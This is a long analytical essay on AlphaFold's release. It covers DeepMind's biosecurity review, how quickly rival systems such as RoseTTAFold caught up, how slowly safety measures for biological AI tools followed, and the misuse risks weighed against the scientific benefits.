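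In 2022, Ewan Birney, the director of EMBL-EBI, thought that letting anybody determine a protein's structure was far less risky than letting anybody use a drug discovery algorithm. TIME had reported that researchers at a drug company needed only small tweaks to get such an algorithm to generate molecules like the nerve agent VX. That software proposes new molecules, whereas AlphaFold starts from a protein sequence that the user already has. Birney's distinction is sound, although he was not impartial, because his institute was DeepMind's partner in the database. He also argued that if AlphaFold did help someone design a dangerous compound, many more scientists could use the same technology to design antidotes or vaccines. This safety argument is less convincing, because a vaccine or an antidote may come too late for the first victims.

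The consultation's treatment of later technology is harder to assess. Griffin and colleagues stress that AlphaFold can't design a new protein, but they acknowledge that it grew out of the same ideas as tools that can, and that it helped that field progress. In the 2020–2021 discussions, DeepMind asked how AlphaFold might interact with future advances and concluded that those advances would need careful evaluation. But once the code was public, other people could build on it without asking DeepMind, and nobody had to carry out that evaluation. The experts may have considered this and still favoured release, since many of them thought the benefits of open access were large, but the published summaries are too short to tell.

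DeepMind's account is probably accurate about the main steps, and its judgement about direct misuse was reasonable given what people knew in 2021. But the review is weak evidence that the process would have stopped a dangerous system, because the experts thought the risk was low and the company wanted to release AlphaFold, so the committee never had to choose between safety and the company's wishes.

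### What filled the seven and a half months

The public evidence suggests that DeepMind spent most of the seven and a half months between its CASP14 announcement and AlphaFold's release on publication and engineering. If it had used that time to assess risks, AlphaFold would be an example of a developer delaying a release for safety.

DeepMind had to get two papers through peer review and prepare the code for other people to use. According to The Verge, it also made the system 16 times faster after CASP14. Hassabis wrote in July 2021 that DeepMind had worked with EMBL-EBI on the database for "the past few months" and had just finished the enormous amount of work needed to keep its CASP promise. Computing the predictions was a small part of this work. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2021) that AlphaFold produced the first 350,000 structures in about 48 hours.

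The risk review may have gone on alongside this work. DeepMind hasn't given dates for the last consultation or for the committee's decision, so the length of the review is unknown. But the company has never said that the review delayed the release, and it would have had an incentive to mention a delay that made it look careful.

A few researchers got help from AlphaFold before July. Marcelo Sousa, a biochemist at the University of Colorado, had spent ten years trying to work out a protein's structure from data on a sample. With a prediction from DeepMind, his team solved it in 15 minutes. Groups working on neglected diseases, plastic-eating enzymes and the virus that causes Covid also used the system or its predictions early.

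Giving selected users early access can be a safety measure if some of them look for dangerous uses before everyone else gets the tool. DeepMind's early partners were scientists with useful problems to solve, and they showed that AlphaFold could help with those problems. The company has not described any exercise in which specialists tried to misuse AlphaFold.

### What RoseTTAFold implies about delay

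DeepMind could not have kept the capability to itself for long, even if its committee had wanted more time. On the day the company released AlphaFold's code, a team led by David Baker at the University of Washington published a rival system, RoseTTAFold. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team built it from what DeepMind had said at the CASP14 conference.

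DeepMind had not yet published its method, but its talk had listed the main advances, including attention, end-to-end training and a design that passed information back and forth between the related sequences and a map of distances. Baek and colleagues tried many combinations of these ideas. They first built a network with two "tracks", one for the sequences and one for the distances between amino acids. It was considerably better than their previous system, which had been the best at CASP14 after AlphaFold. They then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates and let information flow among all three, which worked best.

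They had this running early enough to enter it in a continuous blind test from 15 May 2021, five and a half months after DeepMind's announcement. The test, called CAMEO, asks automatic servers to predict structures that experimenters have sent to the Protein Data Bank but that are not yet public. Over the next five weeks, RoseTTAFold beat all the other servers in the test on 69 targets of medium or high difficulty. (AlphaFold wasn't one of them.)

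A June preprint of the same work, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network*, described the system's accuracy as approaching DeepMind's. By mid-July, the Institute for Protein Design (2021), which Baker directs, reported that people had submitted more than 4,500 proteins to the system's web server in a month. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* (2021) announced that scientists who had waited months for this kind of access no longer had to wait.

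RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold on the CASP14 proteins. Baek and colleagues thought limited hardware might be one reason, since it restricted the size of the models they could try. But RoseTTAFold was accurate enough for some of the same work. They used it to solve four protein structures from X-ray data after attempts using known structures as a guide had failed. Predictions from their previous system had not been good enough for this. A user with that sort of problem would have had a workable substitute even if DeepMind had kept AlphaFold private.

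Once DeepMind had outlined its method, it could probably have withheld most of the practical capability for only about half a year. It could have kept its lead in accuracy for longer, though it is hard to say how much longer. Liam McGuffin, who develops protein prediction software at Reading University, told The Verge that academics would eventually have achieved the same thing, but more slowly because they had fewer resources.

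This estimate depends on DeepMind's choices, because its talk helped the University of Washington team. If DeepMind had presented only its scores, other groups would have known that high accuracy was possible but not how to get it, and they would probably have taken longer. If it had stayed out of CASP14, they would not have known that such accuracy was possible. Before the event, AlQuraishi had forecast comparable accuracy near the end of the decade. DeepMind therefore had the most control over timing before it presented the system in November 2020. It had started thinking about risks by then, but Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe the committee's decision only for the later releases. They don't say whether anyone considered withholding the outline of the method.

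Even if a regulator had been able to forbid the release of AlphaFold, it would have achieved little unless it could also have stopped a university in another country from publishing RoseTTAFold, a similar system. A review that applied only to DeepMind would have delayed such systems by perhaps a few months, and the delay would have helped only if someone had used it to prepare other safety measures. Baek and colleagues discuss what RoseTTAFold could do for the study of disease and for drug discovery, but not how anyone might misuse it.

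Instead of publishing AlphaFold's code or keeping the system private, DeepMind could have offered predictions only through its own website, where it could have refused some requests or shut the service down if problems appeared. Hassabis told reporters in 2022 that future systems might need a similar restriction, because open-sourcing everything could help bad actors. Restricting AlphaFold this way would have added little control, though, because the code for RoseTTAFold was already public. A user whom DeepMind turned away could have run that instead and gotten a somewhat less accurate prediction.

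## How long did safety measures take to follow AlphaFold?

Safety measures aimed at biological AI tools began to appear about three years after DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold, and almost all of those still in place are voluntary. This delay counts as a lag only if the measures were needed sooner, and anyone could probably still download AlphaFold under a framework that biosecurity specialists published in 2026. The evidence of a lag is stronger for later, more hazardous tools, but AlphaFold's sudden arrival explains at most part of that delay.

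### Why control tends to come late

Law tends to change more slowly than technology, which writers on technology law call the "pacing problem." Legislators have to notice a new capability, agree that it needs rules and pass a law, and then an agency often has to work out the details. Suppose this takes ten years from the first clear signs of an advance. The law will be five years late if the advance takes five years, and almost ten years late if it takes a few months. A sudden jump makes the delay longer, but slow institutions would have been late anyway.

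The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that a technology is easiest to control while it is new, when people know too little about its effects to control it well. By the time they know enough, so much depends on the technology that changing it is difficult and expensive.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments dealing with general-purpose AI. Systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Collingridge worried about losing the power to act. The evidence dilemma also includes the risk of acting on a bad guess, so on this view waiting is sometimes right.

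Control over AlphaFold's software fits Collingridge's description well. Nobody could recall the code once it was public, so outsiders could have influenced its release only in the seven and a half months after the announcement, when they still knew little about how AlphaFold worked.

People can also control access to the DNA used to make harmful proteins. Someone who wants to use such a protein has to make it, and a common way to start is to order DNA that encodes it. The company that makes the DNA can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and refuse it, whatever software the customer used. This screening is still possible after an AI tool has spread around the world, so the Collingridge dilemma is milder here than for software that can do damage by itself. But screening has gaps, and Griffin and colleagues mention benchtop machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory as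 one challenge for it.

### What arrived, and when

The table counts calendar months from AlphaFold's unveiling in November 2020 and from its open release in July 2021. The second count is closer to a governance lag, which starts when people can use a capability. The table omits DeepMind's 2020–2021 consultation because it came before the release.

| Date | Measure | Months since unveiling | Months since release | Voluntary or binding | Latest status |
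|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110, with a special threshold for biological models | 35 | 27 | Binding | Rescinded |
| March 2024 | Commitments by protein-design scientists | 40 | 32 | Voluntary | Over 170 signatories, open to more |
| May 2024 | DeepMind's biosecurity statement and trial block for AlphaFold 3 | 42 | 34 | Voluntary | No trial results in DeepMind's July 2026 summary |
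| September 2025 | Risk index of biological AI tools from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 58 | 50 | Advisory | RAND is building a continuously updated version |
| January 2026 | Managed-access framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) | 62 | 54 | Voluntary | Available as guidance |
| January 2026 | US Senate bill S.3741 on DNA screening | 62 | 54 | Binding if passed | In committee in June 2026 |
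| Autumn 2026 | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | about 70 | about 62 | Research programme | Newly set up |

Executive Order 14110 was the only binding measure here to take effect. It made biological threats a focus of testing for AI models and, as Peppin (2025) notes, set a lower threshold of computing power for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The US government has since rescinded it. Peppin also points to the European Union's AI Act, which mentions biological risks, but in connection with general-purpose models, a category that does not include AlphaFold.

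The scientists' commitments came out of a 2023 meeting that David Baker's Institute for Protein Design convened. The signatories, who include Baker, lead research teams in the field, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. They promise, among other things, to report concerning research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders to the industry's standard. Neither promise limits what software they may publish. In December 2025 the institute released RFdiffusion3, an open-source protein design tool about ten times faster than its predecessor, according to Teran (2026) in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*.

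The American bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, also concentrates on DNA. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write regulations on the security of DNA synthesis. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that companies would have to screen both their orders and their customers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill with Amy Klobuchar on 29 January and announced it on 4 February, so some accounts give the later date. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, still listed it in committee in June. Even if the bill passed, the Commerce Department would need time to write the rules.

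The executive branch has moved faster on research it funds. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the new screening system for federally funded research workable and urges Congress to extend it to everyone else.

Neither measure would fully solve the problem. Teran reports that analysts are concerned about the bill's reliance on comparing orders with known sequences, because AI design tools can produce working proteins that resemble nothing on the lists. AlphaFold can't design proteins, so it doesn't create this loophole by itself.

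Britain's new lab is a different sort of response. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that it will have £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that DeepMind will work closely with it on research. The lab is meant to speed up the search for medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It may well produce better safeguards, but these are still being developed more than five years after AlphaFold's release.

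### AlphaFold 3 and its review

DeepMind's practice changed faster than the law. On 8 May 2024 it announced AlphaFold 3, which can predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules, including drugs. Griffin and colleagues published their seven-page explanation of the biosecurity review the same day. The company's fullest account for AlphaFold 2 had come fourteen months after that model's release.

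A DeepMind team worked with outside experts to assess possible risks and benefits, and the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assessment. Griffin and colleagues say that DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from DNA synthesis and virology to national security. That figure covers all of AlphaFold's development since 2020, so it presumably includes many of the 30 or more people consulted about AlphaFold 2. We can't tell from it how many examined AlphaFold 3.

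They concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not bring a "material uplift in risk" compared with other readily available structure prediction tools. Uplift means the extra help a tool gives someone trying to cause harm. The comparison makes sense for a decision about one release, because withholding the tool would only have removed the extra help. It works less well for a series of releases. If, for example, each new version gave 10% more help than the one before, no single version would look alarming, but the fifth would give about 60% more help than the original tool. Part of the baseline for AlphaFold 3 was DeepMind's own AlphaFold 2, which it had released openly.

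The company also planned to block a small number of viral protein sequences on AlphaFold Server, the free website through which scientists could use the new system. Griffin and colleagues presented this as a trial for future, more powerful tools, not as a response to a danger they had found. One difficulty is that such a block could stop legitimate research, since a vaccine researcher may need the same viral protein as someone with bad intentions. DeepMind hoped to share what it learned, but Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) doesn't mention the trial. It describes access for trusted researchers and an attempt to watermark AI-generated biological sequences so that DNA companies can recognise them.

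### The dispute over access

At launch, the website was the only way for outsiders to use AlphaFold 3. *Nature* published the paper without the code, although its policy asks authors to make code promptly available. Ten scientists objected in a letter to the editors that the paper disclosed about as much as an announcement on a company website would. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May, according to Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, an opinion piece by Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who works on protein engineering. The critics wanted to check the paper's results and build on them. No outsider had verified those results, whereas AlphaFold 2 had gone through a blind test at CASP14.

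People also disagreed about why DeepMind had held the code back. Pushmeet Kohli, who led its science work, told a *Nature* reporter that the company had to balance access for scientists against commercial drug discovery at its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. Magdalena Skipper, the journal's editor-in-chief, appeared to suggest to other reporters that the reason was biosecurity and ethics. Johnson found the concern understandable but noted that DeepMind had never given that reason.

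The commercial explanation has much better support. Kohli gave it himself, and he and his colleagues had just published their conclusion that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release. Biosecurity may still have influenced *Nature*'s decision, since editors can have worries that a company doesn't share. The restriction also had some safety value whatever its motive, because DeepMind could block sequences only while people had to use its website.

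Johnson thought DeepMind was entitled to choose how to release its own software. He mainly objected that *Nature* had made an exception for a large company. He suggested publishing the code without the trained model, as DeepMind had done for AlphaMissense. Researchers could then inspect the method, but anyone who wanted a working copy would have to train it from scratch, at considerable expense.

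After the protests, Kohli promised that academics would be able to download the model within six months. DeepMind released the code in November 2024, about six months after the launch. Carter and Butchello (2026) describe the resulting arrangement in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*: anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, and people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights, the numbers a network learns in training and needs to run.

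By then others had caught up. In the same month that DeepMind released its code, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a similar model that was open and that companies could also use. Teran reports that by spring 2026 Boltz-1's successor, Boltz-2, was widely used, and the OpenFold consortium, another open project, had published preview models and all its training data.

So exclusive access lasted roughly half a year, about as long as Baker's team took to get RoseTTAFold running after DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2. In both cases, other groups built a usable substitute far faster than anyone produced the measures in the table. A developer that holds a system back for safety can therefore expect to gain months, which would be enough time to finish a nearly ready safety measure but not to design one and get it through a legislature.

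### How many tools have safeguards

Most biological AI tools have been released with fewer precautions than AlphaFold 3. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, Villalobos and Atanasov put the share at under 3% of more than 360 models. The two figures probably come from the same finding, or nearly the same one. Villalobos and Atanasov counted filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals of dangerous requests and limits on access as safeguards. The most capable models tended to have more of these, and they gave AlphaFold 3 as an example.

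A larger survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024, and finds documented safeguards for 3.2%. The survey includes large language models, the general systems behind chatbots, which raise that figure considerably. Of the leading language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of all the other models, or about 17 specialised biological models. Only 2.5% of all the models surveyed had a risk assessment before release, and 60% of those were language models.

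The survey may miss some safeguards. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the data from published papers, so any precaution that developers didn't write down wouldn't appear. Its staff checked every model that seemed to have safeguards, but they fully reviewed only 72 models by hand, so the remaining errors are more likely to be missed safeguards than safeguards recorded by mistake.

A documented safeguard may also offer little protection. Some developers, including those of Evo 2, remove dangerous viruses from the training data and then publish the weights, but a skilled user can train the model further on the data they removed.

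The larger problem is deciding which models to count, since many biological models would not help an attacker. A field in which 97% of models had no safeguards could still be safe if all the dangerous models were among the other 3%. To find out whether dangerous models lack safeguards, someone has to rate the hazard of each model.

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 state-of-the-art AI biological tools, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed a closer look. The other 29 gave less cause for worry. Several of the Red tools could, for example, predict which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape people's immunity. Zakaria's (2026) presentation of the work, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled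 Biological Tools*, also lists the development of new pathogens among the possible harmful uses.

Thirteen out of 57 is 23%, the same share that Bengio and colleagues give for leading biological tools with high potential for misuse, so the two figures are probably one finding. RAND's summary doesn't name the tools or show how AlphaFold would rate. One also can't combine the index with Epoch AI's surveys to work out how many Red tools lack safeguards, because the surveys cover different sets of models. Because safeguards are so rare among specialised models, it would be surprising if all 13 tools had good ones, but that is a guess.

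Yassif, Teran and Palmer conclude in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* that protections for biological models have not kept pace with what the models can do. The technical work is still at an early stage, and the method they propose, from NTI, is so far only a proof of concept for one type of tool. These tools take a target protein from the user and design a new protein that sticks to it. NTI's method checks the target before the tool designs anything, because people can list dangerous targets in advance but can't list every new design. It uses a language model trained on proteins to compare them by what they do as well as by the order of their amino acids.

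Safeguards are rare partly because universities build most of the publicly documented models. Carter and Butchello found that institutions with few resources or high staff turnover can struggle to maintain even a simple registration system. A research group can't easily keep vetting users for years after its main programmer leaves. These problems would exist even if the tools had improved gradually.

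### Delay or justified inaction

Carter and Butchello offer the best available test of whether AlphaFold needed safety measures it didn't get. They sort biological AI tools into four levels of risk and set access rules for each. Developers can publish everything and let anyone use it at the lowest level, but at the highest, only people with a verified identity and a specific project should get the full model.

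Their example of a tool at the lowest level is a model trained on protein sequences and structures that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules. AlphaFold 2 is similar but less capable in one respect, because it was built to predict the structures of single proteins. By this standard, DeepMind was right to publish everything in 2021 and did not need to restrict access.

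AlphaFold works across a wide range of organisms, which Carter and Butchello treat as a risk factor, so one could argue for placing it at the next level up. But at that level anyone could still have used it through a website. The practical difference would have been a registration form for downloads, requiring little more than a working email address and an affiliation with a suitable institution.

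Carter and Butchello wrote with hindsight and might have been more cautious in 2021, before years had passed without a known case of misuse. (*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had found no publicly recorded attempt to cause harm with such tools.) They also describe their guidance as a starting point. The right level could change if AI agents make specialised tools easier to use, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) treats that combination as a new source of risk. Still, Carter and Butchello had every reason to look for hazards, and they put a similar tool in the lowest category. That makes it hard to argue that safety measures lagged seriously behind AlphaFold itself.

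The evidence dilemma helps to show what harm early restrictions might have done. If a government had required strict vetting for structure prediction software in 2021, the rule would have affected a widely used tool. By Google's count, more than 1.8 million people had used that tool or its earlier versions by 2024. The rule would have given little protection, and officials might have found it hard to repeal. In this case, waiting for better evidence seems to have been the right choice.

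The same defence doesn't work for tools that design new proteins or predict how a virus could become more dangerous. DeepMind had concluded by 2021 that future advances would need careful evaluation, but general guidance on how to sort such tools by risk and control access to them came only in 2026. Carter and Butchello say that until then developers had few resources to help them decide which tools were risky and what to do about them. For the more hazardous tools this looks like a lag, but nobody can say how long it was without knowing when each tool became dangerous enough to need controls.

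It is unclear how much of this lag AlphaFold's suddenness caused, because slower progress might also have delayed the safety measures. AlQuraishi had expected comparable accuracy near the end of the 2020s. If it had arrived in 2028 and the safety documents had still been written when they were, the scientists' commitments would have been four years old and the access framework two. That would seem to support the claim that a jump doesn't allow the time safety measures need, but it is doubtful that people would have written those documents on the same dates without AlphaFold. Griffin and colleagues say that biosecurity became a much more prominent topic because AI and biology had recently advanced so fast. With slower progress, the scientists might not have met in 2023 at all.

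DNA screening is a useful comparison because it began long before AlphaFold. Some gene synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen their orders. Seventeen years later, American law still doesn't require every company to do so. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusually broad support for binding rules, including from industry and both parties. The obstacles she discusses include gridlock in Congress, limits on jurisdiction and the risk that companies will gain too much influence over their regulators. These would have slowed the law even if protein prediction had improved gradually.

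AlphaFold is therefore only modest evidence that sudden advances leave too little time for safety measures. Institutions were slow to respond, but they were also slow to act on DNA screening, where they had plenty of warning. Suddenness probably mattered most for preparation that would have taken little effort, such as agreeing in advance on how to judge the hazard of a new biological tool. This would not have required restricting AlphaFold, and if a standard had existed by July 2021, developers of the more dangerous tools could have used it four and a half years earlier.

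## What has AlphaFold's open release cost?

Nobody has publicly shown that AlphaFold's open release hurt anyone, and the tool probably gave attackers little direct help. The main downside is probably indirect, because AlphaFold helped researchers build protein-design tools, some of which are more hazardous than AlphaFold itself. But a rival system that was already available when DeepMind released AlphaFold's code offered much of the same help. Holding AlphaFold back for a longer review would also have had a downside, mostly lost research time.

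AlphaFold clearly met the lag argument's condition that people can use a capability before suitable safety measures exist. By September 2022, according to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of people from more than 190 countries had visited the database and used the code. The American executive order that set a special threshold for biological models came a year later. It is much harder to check whether serious harm followed.

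### The misuse record

DeepMind has made two public statements about misuse. In September 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that they were not aware of any misuse or harm related to AlphaFold and were still watching for it. In May 2024, Griffin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no credible report of anyone using, or trying to use, an AI model to design more harmful pathogens or toxins. AlphaFold is not a design tool, so the second statement does not cover it.

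The 2022 statement appears to be Google DeepMind's latest direct comment on misuse of AlphaFold. The company's July 2026 summary of its work on biological risk mentions AlphaFold only for its benefits.

Outside assessments are more recent but less specific. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described experiments showing what biological AI tools could do, but no case of anyone using one to hurt people. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from the University of Texas at Austin, that no published study has demonstrated AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests to confirm that it works. The lack of published work by specialists makes it less likely that an amateur has done this in secret, although a government laboratory might not publish its results.

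Neither group investigated what AlphaFold's users had done with it. In 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that no third party had published a biosecurity assessment of any AI model trained on biological sequences or structures. AlphaFold had been public for more than three years by then. The lack of known harm from its release therefore partly reflects a lack of investigation.

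### Why direct harm was hard

AlphaFold is easy to run, at least in the online notebook that DeepMind provided. The hard part for an attacker would have been doing something with the result. A predicted shape is far from a weapon. Chan and colleagues treat the following as separate technical achievements:

- predicting a structure
- improving an existing sequence
- designing a protein that works
- writing a whole genome
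- building a living organism from it
- giving that organism dangerous properties.

AlphaFold does only the first of these. To cause a pandemic, an organism would also need several traits at once, such as the ability to spread between hosts and evade their immune systems, and a predicted protein shape doesn't provide them.

A fair estimate of uplift also has to subtract what people could already do. Pannu and colleagues recommend judging biological models against earlier technology, including ordinary internet search. Before AlphaFold, the Protein Data Bank already let anyone download measured structures of proteins from viruses and other pathogens. AlphaFold probably added least for the best-studied pathogens, since laboratories had already measured many of their protein structures. Griffin and colleagues report that some specialists think an attacker would have easier options that don't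 involve AI.

Laboratory work is another obstacle to misuse. MITRE (2024), an American research organisation, judged that most groups would struggle to carry out AI-assisted biology because they lack hands-on experience, materials and equipment. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks modelled on virus research. Chatbots can explain a procedure and suggest what went wrong, whereas AlphaFold gives no practical instructions. Since even chatbots did not significantly help, AlphaFold seems unlikely to have turned a novice into a threat.

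Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that disputes how high these barriers are, arguing that people overstate the importance of hands-on knowledge and that newer models can supply more of it. The barriers also matter much less for a government with trained staff and good laboratories. It gains proportionally less from AlphaFold because it could already measure structures itself, but a small saving of time might be more useful to it than a large one would be to an amateur who can't finish the project. The case for low direct harm is therefore strong for individuals and small groups, but weaker for states.

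### AlphaFold's part in protein design

A protein designer works in the opposite direction from AlphaFold. The designer starts with a function, such as sticking to a particular virus protein, and looks for a sequence that will fold into a suitable shape. Design software can propose thousands of candidates, many of which would fail in the laboratory. The designer runs each one through a structure predictor and discards those whose predicted shape differs from the intended one. A team that has 10,000 candidates but can make only 100 proteins will waste far fewer experiments this way.

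Griffin and colleagues acknowledge AlphaFold's "shared intellectual lineage" with design tools. But these tools draw on AlphaFold in different ways, and only some of them depended on its open release.

David Baker's group published RFdiffusion in 2023, after retraining the RoseTTAFold network to turn random noise into new protein structures. BindCraft, an academic tool from 2024, runs a version of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind trained on protein complexes. It changes a sequence gradually until the network predicts that the protein will bind to its target. DeepMind's AlphaProteo also designs proteins that bind to chosen targets. Chan and colleagues report that its designs bound 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods, across seven targets.

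| Design tool | What it took from AlphaFold | Did it need AlphaFold's open release? |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | Ideas, by way of RoseTTAFold; predictions to check designs | Only for checking designs |
| BindCraft | A trained AlphaFold network | Yes |
| AlphaProteo | Predicted structures as training data | No, since DeepMind already had them |
| ProGen and Evo | No trained network; both learn from sequences | No |

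ProGen and Evo belong to another branch of the field, language models that learn patterns in protein or DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Chan and colleagues describe working enzymes that researchers made with ProGen, and 16 viable bacteria-infecting viruses whose genomes came from Evo and its successor. Most of this work would probably have happened without AlphaFold.

Some of the most worrying tools seem less closely related to AlphaFold than protein design tools are. RAND's example of a high-concern function is predicting which mutations might let a virus escape people's immunity, and DeepMind never validated AlphaFold for predicting the effects of mutations. But MITRE considered designing proteins that affect how a pathogen interacts with its host a real and potentially serious risk. That is much closer to what BindCraft and RFdiffusion do, although the same ability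 is useful for designing medicines.

In 2025, Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reported that protein design tools could produce versions of dangerous proteins that DNA-order screening missed. Screening providers have since patched this gap.

### How much of that risk belongs to AlphaFold

One way to divide the responsibility is to ask how much sooner the hazardous tools arrived because of the release:

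$$\text{cost of the release} \approx \text{yearly harm from later tools} \times \text{years gained}$$

If other groups would have matched AlphaFold's full accuracy a year later, for instance, the release added about a year of whatever harm depends on that accuracy. Design tools would have come anyway, so the release isn't responsible for all the harm they ever do.

The open release probably did not save rivals many years. RoseTTAFold was already public when DeepMind published AlphaFold's code, and it was good enough for much of the same work. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) names both systems as accurate predictors trained on structures in the Protein Data Bank, so rivals did not need DeepMind's permission to get training data. ESMFold, a later predictor, used a language model instead of sets of related sequences.

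This estimate covers only the release of the code and database. RoseTTAFold was available so soon partly because DeepMind had outlined AlphaFold's method in November 2020. Without AlphaFold, comparable accuracy might have arrived seven to ten years later, going by AlQuraishi's expectations. One could therefore defend a much larger estimate for the project as a whole, but keeping the code private in July 2021 would not have caused that delay.

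Under the formula, a year of access also does the same harm whenever it falls. But if safety measures improve over time, an early year does more harm than a late one. A design tool that arrived in 2023, for example, faced weaker DNA screening than it would in 2026. This is the most plausible way AlphaFold's speed could have done damage. The amount of damage depends on how much harm the design tools do, and no publicly known attack has involved one.

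### Did AlphaFold make open release a habit?

Developers often publish biological tools without restrictions, even when the tools look dangerous. Of the 13 tools that a study by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated as high concern, 8 (61.5%) were fully open source, Bengio and colleagues report. Chan and colleagues add that 82.5% of the 57 leading tools in the study had at least one open component. They also report that the study found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers were apparently no more careful with the hazardous tools than with the others.

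If they had learned to do this from AlphaFold, that would be a serious harm. Zakaria points out that many such tools need only modest computing power and open data, so many groups can build them.

But the habit of open sharing is older than AlphaFold. The Protein Data Bank was already public, and CASP had long brought competitors together to explain their methods. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera (2025) notes that the developers of these tools are commonly academics who value open science and collaboration, and who could rarely afford to run controlled access. Baker's team would very likely have published RoseTTAFold openly whatever DeepMind did, and the RoseTTAFold preprint came out a month before AlphaFold's code.

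AlphaFold may still have strengthened the expectation of openness. The scientists who protested in 2024 compared AlphaFold 3 unfavourably with its predecessor, and DeepMind released the code within about six months. A company that had never published AlphaFold 2 might have faced less pressure. But DeepMind, which supposedly set the example, was moving away from it within three years. It limits commercial use of AlphaFold 3's downloadable weights, and Bengio and colleagues list AlphaProteo among the tools that only selected researchers can use. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, went further in 2026 and kept a more powerful drug-discovery model entirely to itself, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Commercial motives probably explain much of this.

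Chan and colleagues think developers often release openly by default, without deliberately assessing the risk. DeepMind says it assessed AlphaFold's risk, but few later developers have documented any assessment before release. Later developers were open, as DeepMind was in 2021, but their field already favoured openness. Most didn't adopt DeepMind's practice of consulting people first, which is hard to blame on AlphaFold.

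### What a longer review would have cost science

The benefits of AlphaFold are large, but the most impressive numbers come from the people who made it.

| Measure | Figure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| People who used AlphaFold or visited its database | Hundreds of thousands by September 2022 | DeepMind |
| Users, including those of earlier versions | More than 1.8 million by 2024 | Google |
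| Predicted structures in the free database | More than 200 million | DeepMind and EMBL-EBI |
| People who took the free AlphaFold course | More than 10,000 by May 2024 | DeepMind |
| Measured structures in the Protein Data Bank | More than 230,000 in 2025 | Rivera |

These figures are a poor measure of how much science AlphaFold made possible. Someone who looked up a single protein counts as a user. The database also includes predictions in which AlphaFold had little confidence, so having about 1,000 times as many predicted structures as measured ones doesn't mean biologists know 1,000 times as much.

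Particular research projects are better evidence, and Griffin and colleagues describe three on major infectious diseases. A team at the University of Oxford used laboratory data and AlphaFold to determine the first full-length structure of a protein on the surface of the malaria parasite. The structure showed where transmission-blocking antibodies attach, which is useful for designing a vaccine. Another team had spent nearly ten years on a family of proteins that help tuberculosis bacteria collect nutrients, and used AlphaFold with imaging data to work out how the proteins fit together. A third group studied two proteins that cholera bacteria need to enter a protective state. DeepMind chose these examples, so they are probably among the best, but outside scientists did the work.

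AlphaFold has also won independent recognition for its scientific value. Rivera notes that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Hassabis and John Jumper for structure prediction, and to Baker for protein design. Yudkowsky's complaint that AlphaFold had changed little outside the laboratory was reasonable in 2021 and is still partly valid. The malaria and tuberculosis results are steps towards treatments, and Griffin and colleagues don't claim that they have cured anyone.

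Even so, a small chance of a treatment could make delay very harmful. Malaria causes about 610,000 deaths a year. If research with AlphaFold led to a vaccine that prevented a tenth of them, each month's delay in the vaccine would mean about 5,000 more deaths. Nobody knows whether this research will produce such a vaccine, or whether releasing AlphaFold a month later in 2021 would have delayed the vaccine by a month. Still, a reviewer who considered only possible misuse would have left out the larger number of people who might benefit.

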